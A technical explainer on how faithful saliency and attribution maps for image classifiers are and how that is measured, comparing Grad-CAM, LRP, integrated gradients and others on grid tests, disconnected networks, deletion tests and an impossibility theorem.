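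1. For each neuron and class, they took the ten training photos with the highest activation.
2. They drew a Grad-CAM map for the neuron on each photo and kept the area above half of the map's maximum.
3. They computed the IoU of this area with the outline of each attribute and averaged it over the ten photos.
4. For each attribute, they selected the neuron with the highest average.
5. They computed the IoU again on test photos that had played no part in the selection.

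The neuron matched to dogs' floppy ears had an average IoU above 0.5 on the test photos. Testing on separate photos matters because the best of many neurons will always look good on the photos used to select it.

Grad-CAM works well here because different neurons have different activation maps, and gradients have little to do with it. In a ResNet, each neuron in the second-to-last layer is the average of one channel's activation map, so its gradient is the same at every position in that channel and zero in all other channels. When Grad-CAM is applied to the last convolutional layer, its map is therefore that channel's activation map, enlarged to the size of the photo.

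All the test photos in this comparison were of dogs with floppy ears, so a neuron that responds to any dog's head might also have scored well. Photos of dogs with upright ears, or the scores of other neurons on the same photos, would help to rule this out.

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to describe, since a network can spread one concept over many channels. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, let the user define a concept with example photos, such as 30 pictures of something striped. They average a layer's activations over these examples, subtract the average over random photos and then average over positions. This gives one weight $p_i^c$ per channel, and the map for concept $c$ is

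$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i^c\, F_i\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is the activation map of channel $i$ for the photo in question. No signal travels back to the pixels, so neither image recovery nor convergence can occur. The map does inherit the coarse grid of its layer, and it is only as good as the examples. If most of the striped examples are zebras, it may mark zebras.

The map shows where the network detects the concept but not whether the concept matters to a class. To measure this, De Santis and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations and add up the scores that coincide with the concept. In a network trained to classify celebrities by gender, both "lipstick" and "beard" contributed substantially to the predictions.

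Sparse autoencoders remove the need for examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can examine each feature as they would a neuron. De Santis and colleagues call the results in vision models promising, but warn that the learned features often omit concepts that matter for the task.

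## Does the map mark only inputs that could affect the output?

A map can change completely when the target class changes from "dog" to "cat" and still mark pixels that affect neither score. Detecting this error requires knowing which pixels could have affected the score. Nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network, so researchers use indirect tests. The loosest tests compare the map with the outline of an object. Stricter ones change the network, or generate the data, so that some inputs cannot matter.

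### An object's outline is not the network's evidence

Image collections such as PASCAL VOC include boxes that people drew around the objects, so the easiest test is to check whether the map for "dog" falls inside the dog's box. This assumes that the network uses only what is in the box. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a network could instead predict disease from a watermark on an X-ray. An accurate map would then highlight the watermark and fail the test, while a map that highlighted the lungs would pass and hide the fault from the doctor.

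The box can also include parts of the object that the network doesn't use. If a network recognises zebras by their stripes alone, a map that covers both the stripes and the hooves is partly wrong but still lies entirely inside the box.

The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel is on or very near the object, and it ignores the rest of the map. Suppose the highest-scoring pixel has a score of 5 and is on a dog, while 95 pixels on the lawn have a score of 4 each. This counts as a hit, although the lawn has 380 of the map's total score of 385.

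The energy version of the game uses the whole map. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the score is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{box}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}.$$

The map in the example scores 5/385, or about 1.3%. The energy score is hard to compare between photos, because an evenly coloured map gets a score equal to the share of the photo that the box covers. So a score of 0.6 is poor if the dog fills most of the photo but excellent if the dog is in the distance.

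### Grids of photos

The grid pointing game removes this problem by using whole photos instead of boxes. The experimenter joins $n \times n$ photos of different classes into one large image, draws the map for one class and measures how much of its positive attribution falls in that class's photo. If $P_i$ is the total positive attribution in cell $i$, the localisation score is

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}.$$

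A map that lies entirely inside the correct cell scores 1. An evenly coloured map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid, so the chance level on a 2 by 2 grid is 0.25.

Rao and colleagues used photos for this game that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, reasoning that such photos contain little evidence for any other class. But softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If a photo has a logit of 20 for "husky", 14 for "malamute" and far less for everything else, the network gives "husky" a probability of about 99.8%, even though the photo also contains a lot of evidence for "malamute".

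Every cell in the grid can affect every class score, because the convolutional layers process the whole grid and the network then averages the class scores from all positions. If one cell shows a husky and another a malamute, an accurate map for "malamute" may mark both dogs and lose points for marking the husky. Rao and colleagues found that many of the lowest-scoring maps highlighted features in other cells that the network might have used. A low score can therefore come from an inaccurate map or from an accurate map of a network that used the wrong cell.

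The formula also penalises noisy maps. Suppose the pixels in the target's cell have the scores $(4, -1)$ and those in each of the other three cells have $(3, -3)$. The scores in each of the other cells sum to zero, but the formula counts only positive values, so the result is $4/(4+9)$, or 0.31. This may partly explain why gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did poorly on the grids when Rao and colleagues computed the maps for the input pixels. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the target's cell as inside it.

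LRP did much better, but only with suitable settings of $\gamma$, a parameter that sets how much extra weight positive contributions receive in the backward pass. Rao and colleagues found that the maps localised well with $\gamma$ at 0.1 or above, but poorly with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, especially at the pixels. They think that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs that the map had at the last layers, so a good score at the pixels mostly reflects good localisation at those layers.

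### Cutting the connections

To find out which attributions are definitely wrong, Rao and colleagues changed the network. Their test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), works on the same kind of grid:

1. The convolutional layers process each of the four photos separately. This has the same effect as setting a filter's weights to zero wherever the filter would overlap a neighbouring photo.
2. Each photo gets its own copy of the classification head, the part of the network that turns activations into class scores.
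3. The target is a class score from one of these heads.

No pixel in the other three photos can affect that score, so any attribution there is an error. If those photos were covered with grey instead, attribution there would not necessarily be an error, because the network would still receive the grey squares as input and their shape or position might affect the score.

The photo at the bottom right of the grid has the same class as the one at the top left. A method that highlights everything dog-like will therefore mark both dogs, although only one is connected to the score.

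Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method on two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG19 and ResNet152. The table gives the results with each method at its usual layer, which is the last convolutional layer for the CAM methods and the pixels for the rest:

| Methods | Result on DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Near-perfect | The backward signal to a disconnected cell is zero |
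| LRP with the $z^+$-rule | Near-perfect | No relevance passes through a weight of zero |
| LayerCAM | Near-perfect | It weights each position separately |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM, ScoreCAM | Worse than on ordinary grids | They mark both photos of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | Near-perfect | Covering a disconnected cell changes nothing |
| RISE | Poor | Pixels share credit with whatever else is visible |

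Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, had earlier found the same pattern on two smaller networks, VGG11 and ResNet18.

RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records the class score each time. It then gives each pixel the average score of the images in which that pixel was visible. A disconnected pixel therefore gets credit whenever the dog is visible too. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks. More masks would reduce the noise, but a disconnected pixel would still get the average score instead of zero.

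A perfect score of 1 on DiFull is easy to reach. Guided backpropagation reaches it even though its maps hardly depend on the target. Only one cell is connected to the output being explained, so a map that shows just a faint copy of the photo in that cell scores 1. The plain gradient would score 1 even if the network's weights were random. Rao and colleagues accept that every faithful method must pass the test, but that passing does not make a method faithful, because DiFull cannot check where inside the right cell the attribution falls.

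To answer the objection that nobody uses a network with severed connections, Rao and colleagues also tested a milder version called DiPart. Its convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head reads only the activations at its own photo's position. The receptive fields of these activations extend slightly into the neighbouring photos. The results were very similar, except that the gradient methods' pixel maps now included a narrow band just outside the correct cell. Marking this band is not an error, because those pixels can affect the score.

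### How LRP can mark a disconnected photo

LRP's good result on DiFull depends on how the network is written down. Rao and colleagues show this by adding a layer that leaves every output unchanged.

The new layer copies the activations from the connected photo and adds two units. One holds the sum of all activations from the disconnected photos, and the other holds the negative of that sum. Both feed into the next layer with the same weight, so they cancel.

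For example, suppose the connected photo contributes 2 to a unit and the disconnected activations add up to 6. The unit's value is $2 + 6 - 6 = 2$, the same as before. The $z^+$-rule divides the relevance of 2 among only the positive contributions, 2 and 6. The connected photo gets 0.5 and the disconnected activations get 1.5, so the localisation score falls from 1 to 0.25. The gradient of the unit with respect to the disconnected activations is still $1 - 1 = 0$.

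Training is unlikely to produce exactly this layer, and the result doesn't show that LRP marks disconnected pixels in ordinary networks. But trained networks contain many positive and negative contributions that partly cancel, so a rule that ignores the negative ones can assign relevance to inputs whose total effect is close to zero.

### Why Grad-CAM marks both dogs

Grad-CAM's error can be reproduced in a grid with one channel and one position per photo. The channel responds to dogs, which appear in the top-left and bottom-right photos, so the activations, read row by row, are $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. The target is the dog score of the top-left head, so only the top-left position has a nonzero gradient, and the gradients are $(4, 0, 0, 0)$.

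| Method | Calculation | Map | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of 1, times the activations | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient times activation in each cell | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

As in the two-pixel network, averaging the gradients discards their positions. If the bottom-right photo showed a cat, the activations would be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and Grad-CAM would also score 1. This is why the method looks better in the grid pointing game, where no class occurs twice.

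How much this matters in practice depends on the architecture. In an ordinary ResNet, the gradients within each channel of the last convolutional layer are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. They differ in DiFull only because the experimenters cut connections, so the ResNet152 result mostly applies to a modified network that isn't used in practice. Averaging matters more in VGG, where the gradients vary from position to position.

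Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections in a VGG-like network before training it instead of afterwards. They zeroed all weights between the lower nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows and the first dense layer, and kept them at zero during training, so that the bottom of the image could not affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation photos, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

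They then made 100 test images by placing a strip from one animal photo in the invisible area, below part of another photo of the same class. They made another 100 with an image generator, using prompts for one animal stacked on top of another. As in DiFull, the same class appears in a place that matters and in a place that can't. The table shows how much of each map lies in the invisible area of the first set, measured as the L2 norm there divided by the L2 norm of the whole map:

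| Method | Share in the invisible area |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% |
| Evenly coloured map | 49% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% |

ScoreCAM and AblationCAM also failed, and they do not use gradients, so gradients cannot be the cause. All the methods that failed apply a single weight to each activation map. EigenCAM, which extracts the main pattern in the activation maps without reference to any class, did slightly worse than an evenly coloured map.

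HiResCAM scored 0% because it multiplies the activations in the nine severed rows by gradients of zero. It therefore also blanks some pixels that do affect the output, because the receptive fields of the upper five rows extend down into the part of the image that the severed rows cover.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error exists before training. Their theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one dense layer, in which all weights are random except those for the lower half of the image, which are zero. If the convolutional layer has $V > 20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i, j)$ satisfies

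$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{GC}_{i,j}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2 .$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under that position, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and the activation maps measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The bound depends on the patch's brightness, regardless of whether the position has any connection to the output. The expected value is positive partly because Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so a single random network may well leave a given position blank.

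### Data with a known answer

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and controls the data. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each with a question such as what colour the small cube is. The correct region for the map is the object the question is about. Changing the question changes the correct region even when the scene stays the same, so a method that only traces outlines cannot do well. The paper compares ten methods this way, and some of its results contradict earlier comparisons.

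*FunnyBirds* (2023) provides a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species for measuring how much each part of an object matters. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and software can render the same bird again without one of them. If the species score falls by 3 without the beak and by 1 without the tail, an accurate map should give more weight to the beak. Rendering the bird again avoids the main weakness of occlusion because the new image contains no grey square.

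With both datasets, the experimenters know what information the image contains, but they don't control how the network uses it. The approach is most reliable when the task can be solved in only one way, for instance when only one object in the scene provides the information needed to answer the question.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency maps on logic problems. Each input is a short sequence of numbers that stand for true and false, and a rule made of AND, OR and XOR gates determines the correct output. Some of the numbers play no part in the rule, so they serve as a reference, and no number that the rule needs should score below them.

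Suppose an AND gate has two true inputs, both of which are necessary for the output "true". If a map gives them scores of 0.6 and 0.2 but gives an irrelevant input 0.3, it fails because it ranks the irrelevant input above a necessary one. If both inputs are false, either one is enough to explain the output "false", so a map that marks only one of them is acceptable.

Schwenke and Atzmueller compared 14 methods on 21 datasets of this kind, using small convolutional networks and small transformers. The main results come from the roughly three quarters of networks that reached 100% accuracy. No method captured all the necessary information in every setting. Many performed worse when all inputs of a gate were necessary than when one of several was enough.

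They also found that methods differ in what a negative score means. Integrated gradients worked best with absolute values, DeepLIFT with negative scores set to zero, and Grad-CAM with its scores unchanged. Software that handles negative scores the same way in every map will therefore put some methods at a disadvantage.

This ground truth is weaker than DiFull's because an input that is irrelevant to the rule may still affect the network. Even in a network with 100% accuracy, the logit might be 8 when the irrelevant input is true and 7 when it is false, and an accurate map would then give that input a small score. Schwenke and Atzmueller saw something similar in random forests, a simpler kind of model that they trained for comparison. On the smaller datasets, the forests gave fairly high importance to irrelevant inputs, and the researchers could not explain why.

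### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests work with any network and any photo. A deletion test removes patches of the image from highest to lowest attribution and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better.

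The result depends on what replaces the missing patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested this on breast MRI scans with a vision transformer, which can process an image with some patches hidden from it entirely. Painting patches black in random order gave an area of 0.355, and following the maps gave areas between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly better than random. Hiding the patches instead gave 0.512 for random order and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the black patches made the scans so unlike the training data that confidence fell regardless of where the patches were.

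Even a well-designed deletion test does not show that the marked pixels matter to the chosen class alone. Take again the terrier whose face and fur add 9 to the logits of both "terrier" and "poodle". Suppose that its ears add 1 to "terrier" and that the network's other 998 logits are 0. The probabilities change as follows:

| Photo | "Terrier" | "Poodle" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71% | 26% |
| Without face and fur | 0.3% | 0.1% |
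| Without ears | 47% | 47% |

A deletion test for "terrier" gives a much better score to a map that marks the face and fur first, because removing them almost eliminates the terrier's probability. However, removing them also almost eliminates the probability of "poodle", the closest rival. The network ranks "terrier" above "poodle" only because of the ears, but removing the ears lowers the terrier's probability much less. Recording the poodle's probability at each step would distinguish the two cases, because it falls when the face and fur are removed and rises when the ears are removed.

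Maps with no target class can therefore do well on deletion tests. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers and gives the same map for every class. In Poolpol and colleagues' deletion test, its area was 0.413, far better than random order and about the same as the 0.417 for HiResCAM with a chosen class. The class still affects the result somewhat. In the same test, averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, using absolute gradients, raised its area from 0.336 to 0.475.

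Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, try to measure faithfulness and location together. They work with segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For a dog, the target is the average probability of "dog" inside the dog's outline. They cover the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels inside the outline and record the relative drop in the target, $D_{\text{in}}$. Then they do the same for the pixels outside it to get $D_{\text{out}}$, and define leakage as

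$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|D_{\text{out}}|}{|D_{\text{in}}| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low value is supposed to be good. However, if covering the lawn lowers the probability of "dog", the lawn really does affect the target, and a map that marks it is right. The leakage score penalises such a map, so it again treats the object's outline as the network's evidence.

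In Sakib and colleagues' comparison, a method that covers one region at a time caused the largest drop inside the outline, partly because the test also works by covering pixels. The insertion test instead ranked the segmentation version of Grad-CAM first. They note that insertion tends to favour broad maps and advise against ranking methods by it alone.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large group of methods, it is not safe to conclude from a score of zero that a pixel has no effect, or from a positive score that raising the pixel raises the output. People often read scores in these ways. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function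 would get alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features.

The theorem treats the reading of a map as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. One hypothesis might be that the output stays the same, and the other that it rises. The user sees only the attribution scores and may apply any rule to them. As in medicine, specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

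$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two conditions must hold. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range $x_j \pm \delta$, which a black baseline does unless the pixel is nearly black. The set of possible models must also include models that behave as either hypothesis requires near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

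The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the present value 3, and compare two models:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2), \qquad g(x) = 2 - |x - 2|.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ return 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 3$. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between these two outputs, which is 1 for both models. But at $x = 3$, raising the feature raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so nobody can tell the models apart from the score. With many features, linearity allows the same construction for each one.

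The theorem changes how to interpret an earlier example. The function $q(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, where the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients give 1. Sundararajan and colleagues counted this against the gradient, and they are right if the question is what raised the output between 0 and 2. But the gradient correctly indicates whether a small change to $x$ at 2 would affect the output, and integrated gradients do not.

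Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that the theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. For sufficiently small changes, a test based on the gradient can always distinguish a flat output from a changing one. Linear models are another exception, because most methods describe them correctly. Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but this is not evidence in its favour.

The result is also consistent with the near-perfect scores of integrated gradients on DiFull. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a pixel with no connection to the output. The theorem is about the reverse inference, from a pixel's score to its current effect on the output.

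A worst-case theorem does not show how well the methods work on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tried to predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. All the methods, including the plain gradient, performed about as well as guessing. On tables of data with few features, the gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better than guessing. The image experiment is a harsh test, since a single pixel rarely matters much and people usually look at whole regions of a map. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

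Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, one can set it to $n$ random values within $\delta$ of its present value and check whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixel, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

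$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations have a 92% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

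## What changes when the map is drawn at an intermediate layer?

Researchers usually compute gradients for the pixels and Grad-CAM for the last convolutional layer, but most methods can explain a class score at any layer in between. The choice matters even between neighbouring layers. In the DenseNet comparison, moving the map one layer up made four methods fail the class-overlap test.

### Fine detail or class information

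VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three dense layers. For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a map drawn at the last convolutional layer of each block has these properties:

| Explained layer | Grid | Width of a cell in pixels | Convolutional layers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 224 × 224 | 1 | 13 |
| Block 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 11 |
| Block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 9 |
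| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 6 |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 3 |
| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 0 |

A map at block 5 cannot show anything narrower than 16 pixels. It also covers only how the dense layers used the output of all 13 convolutional layers, and leaves out how those layers computed it.

In return, the class is much easier to predict from the activations at block 5. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer in VGG16 and ResNet50, and its accuracy rose with depth in both networks. Everything the network uses passes through the early layers, but an early channel may respond to vertical edges, which dogs, cats and fences all have. A late channel may respond to dog faces, which makes it much easier to work out which activations support "dog".

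Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off. Maps drawn near the input pixels explain more of the network in finer detail, but they often fail to pick out the right object. Maps drawn near the output highlight the object more clearly, but they are coarse and explain little of the network.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

Rao and colleagues measured the trade-off on seven convolutional networks: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. They used grids of four photos and computed the average localisation score at every depth, from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. The pattern was similar in all seven networks:

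| Method | At the pixels | In between | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Poor | Steadily better | Very good |
| Grad-CAM, AblationCAM | Very poor | Poor until near the end | Good |
| LRP with the $z^+$-rule | Good | Good | Good |

When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at VGG19's input pixels, it highlighted edges in all four photos, whichever class they chose. Its median score was below 0.25, the score of an evenly coloured map.

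At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. In five of the seven networks, this is partly because global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM and gradient times activation differ only by a constant factor and the final ReLU. The ReLU doesn't affect the localisation score, which ignores negative values. The result is more informative for the two VGG networks, where the formulas differ more.

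The plain gradient does not benefit from a late layer in the same way. When global average pooling follows that layer, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so the map is flat and can show which channels matter but not which positions matter. In VGG19, max pooling follows instead and passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window, which gives the map a checkerboard pattern.

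LRP scores well at the pixels mostly because it localises well near the output, so these scores are weak evidence that the map describes the early layers correctly.

These results support the objection to comparing a pixel-level gradient map with a last-layer Grad-CAM map. In VGG19, the gradient passes back through 16 more convolutional layers for the pixel-level map than for Grad-CAM, so a cleaner Grad-CAM map may reflect a better method or only an easier task. Drawing both maps at the same layer removes this difference in difficulty.

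Rao and colleagues suggest that users who want a coarse map apply gradient times input or integrated gradients at the last layer. Both methods localise about as well as Grad-CAM there, and on DiFull neither marked the disconnected dog.

### Blurring a pixel-level map

Noise is part of the problem with pixel-level maps. In the earlier example, the target's photo had the scores $(4, -1)$, the other three photos had $(3, -3)$ each, and the localisation score was 0.31. If we first replace both scores in each pair with their average, the target's photo gets $(1.5, 1.5)$, the others get $(0, 0)$, and the localisation score rises to 1.

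Rao and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average of the scores around it. They tried kernels up to 257 pixels wide on grids of 448 by 448 pixels. On VGG19, integrated gradients explained the whole network from the input pixels, yet with the widest kernel they localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

The blurred maps also did well and badly on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of each pixel-level method and those of last-layer Grad-CAM:

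| Method and network | No blur | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Blurring takes almost no compute, whereas SmoothGrad needs a backward pass for each noisy copy of the photo. SmoothGrad also localised worse than blurring on VGG11. But blurring removes fine detail, which is the main advantage of a pixel-level map. With a kernel of 129 pixels, the maps looked somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. Some attribution also leaked into neighbouring photos, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

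Blurring did not help gradient times input on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. VGG19 normally has no such layers. When they tested a version with them, blurring no longer helped.

Their explanation is that centring the values around zero makes their signs nearly arbitrary. Whether a value counts for or against the class then depends on the constants in the batch normalisation layers, but gradient times input ignores those constants. Suppose a layer subtracts 3 from each value and the result is added to the dog score. A patch of lawn with the value 2 lowers the score by 1, but gradient times input gives it an attribution of +2.

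The missing part can be large. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) multiplied gradients by activations at each layer of ResNet-50 for a photo of a gazelle. The gazelle logit was 18.3, but at many layers the products added up to a negative number. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced all biases, including the constants in the batch normalisation layers, to zero while retraining the network. Afterwards the products added up to the new logit, 20.2, at every layer.

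Blurring can recover a region's contribution only if the sum of the attributions in that region is meaningful. Integrated gradients are complete whether or not the network has biases, which is probably why blurring still improved them on the ResNets.

### Why Grad-CAM needs the last layer

At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging gradients over positions, because the gradient for channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, where $w^c_k$ is the channel's weight for class $c$ and $Z$ is the number of positions.

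One layer earlier, this is no longer true. Let $h^m_{ij}$ be the activations there, and suppose that filters of 1 by 1 pixel with weights $F^{km}$ and a ReLU turn them into the last layer's activations $a^k_{ij}$. Then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h^m_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k\,F^{km}\,\mathbf{1}[a^k_{ij} > 0].$$

The indicator is the ReLU mask, which varies by position. The gradient includes the weight of the dog or cat channel wherever that channel is on.

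Consider a photo with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. The target is "dog", and each pair of numbers gives the left and right positions, leaving out the constant factor $1/Z$:

| Layer and channel | Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM, before the ReLU | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, dog channel | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Last layer, cat channel | (0, 3) | (−1, −1) | (0, −3) | (0, −3) |
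| Earlier layer, edge channel | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |

At the last layer, both methods give $(3, -3)$ in total. At the earlier layer, the activations are the same for both animals and only the gradients differ. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to zero, so its map is blank. If the dog's gradient were 2 instead of 1, the average would be 0.5 and Grad-CAM would mark both animals equally.

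Rebuffi and colleagues give the same explanation for Grad-CAM's failure at earlier layers. Every position receives the same averaged gradient, so the map can separate the classes only if the activations already do. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of VGG16, even though the gradient varies between positions there, because many channels at that depth already respond to specific kinds of objects.

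In the Pointing Game on all the PASCAL VOC test photos, Grad-CAM at the last layer scored 90.3% with ResNet50 and 86.6% with VGG16. At most earlier layers of ResNet50, it scored below 69.6%, the score for always pointing at the centre of the photo.

Other methods have different best layers. ResNet50 has four stages of convolutional layers, and these are the best results on all the photos:

| Method | Best stage of ResNet50 | Accuracy |
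|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 3 | 90.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 90.3% |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 90.2% |
| Selective NormGrad | 4 | 87.4% |
| NormGrad | 3 | 84.6% |
| Gradient, absolute values | 2 | 83.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 82.3% |
| Gradient, signed sum | 2 | 80.0% |

The absolute gradient did best at the second stage because its map is flat at the end of a ResNet. In VGG16, where the gradient varies between positions, it did best at the last layer, matching Grad-CAM's 86.6%. Across all these methods and both networks, the pixels were the best choice only for guided backpropagation on VGG16.

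### Adding up maps from several layers

If early maps are sharp and late maps find the right object, a combination might do both. Rebuffi and colleagues computed a map $m_j$ at several layers, gave each layer a weight $\gamma_j$ and combined the maps in one of two ways:

$$M = \sum_j \gamma_j\, m_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad M = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}.$$

Combining the maps with a weighted product is stricter than using a weighted sum. Suppose an early map gives the dog and the cat 0.9 each, while a late map gives the dog 0.9 and the cat 0.1. With weights of 0.5 each, the dog gets 0.9 either way, but the cat gets 0.5 from the sum and 0.3 from the product. Products generally worked better than sums for gradient times input and selective NormGrad.

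Rebuffi and colleagues tried four sets of weights: equal weights, weights that grow with depth, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer, and the spread of each layer's average activations across photos. The table compares the best single layer with the best combination on the difficult photos:

| Method | ResNet50, one layer | ResNet50, combined | VGG16, one layer | VGG16, combined |
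|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 81.9% | 83.8% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0% | 79.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3% | 82.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 67.9% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 51.6% |

Combining maps across layers helps only if the earlier maps contain useful information about the class. Grad-CAM's earlier maps do not, and including them made the result worse on VGG16. Poorly chosen weights can also hurt. On VGG16, weighting layers by the spread of their activations lowered the accuracy of gradient times input by about seven points, because the spread shrinks in the last two layers and those layers then get too little weight.

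LayerCAM weights each position separately and can also merge its maps from early layers with later ones. But not every layer gives a useful map. Rao and colleagues found that LayerCAM's maps at the input pixels of VGG19 were weak and noisy, much like those of gradient times input.

FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret, adds up layers for a theoretical reason. It starts from a decomposition of the logit that includes the biases, which gradient times input leaves out:

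$$S_c = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_n b_n\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_n}.$$

A convolutional layer adds its bias at every position, so each layer's bias terms form a map. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the photo and adds them to the map for the pixels.

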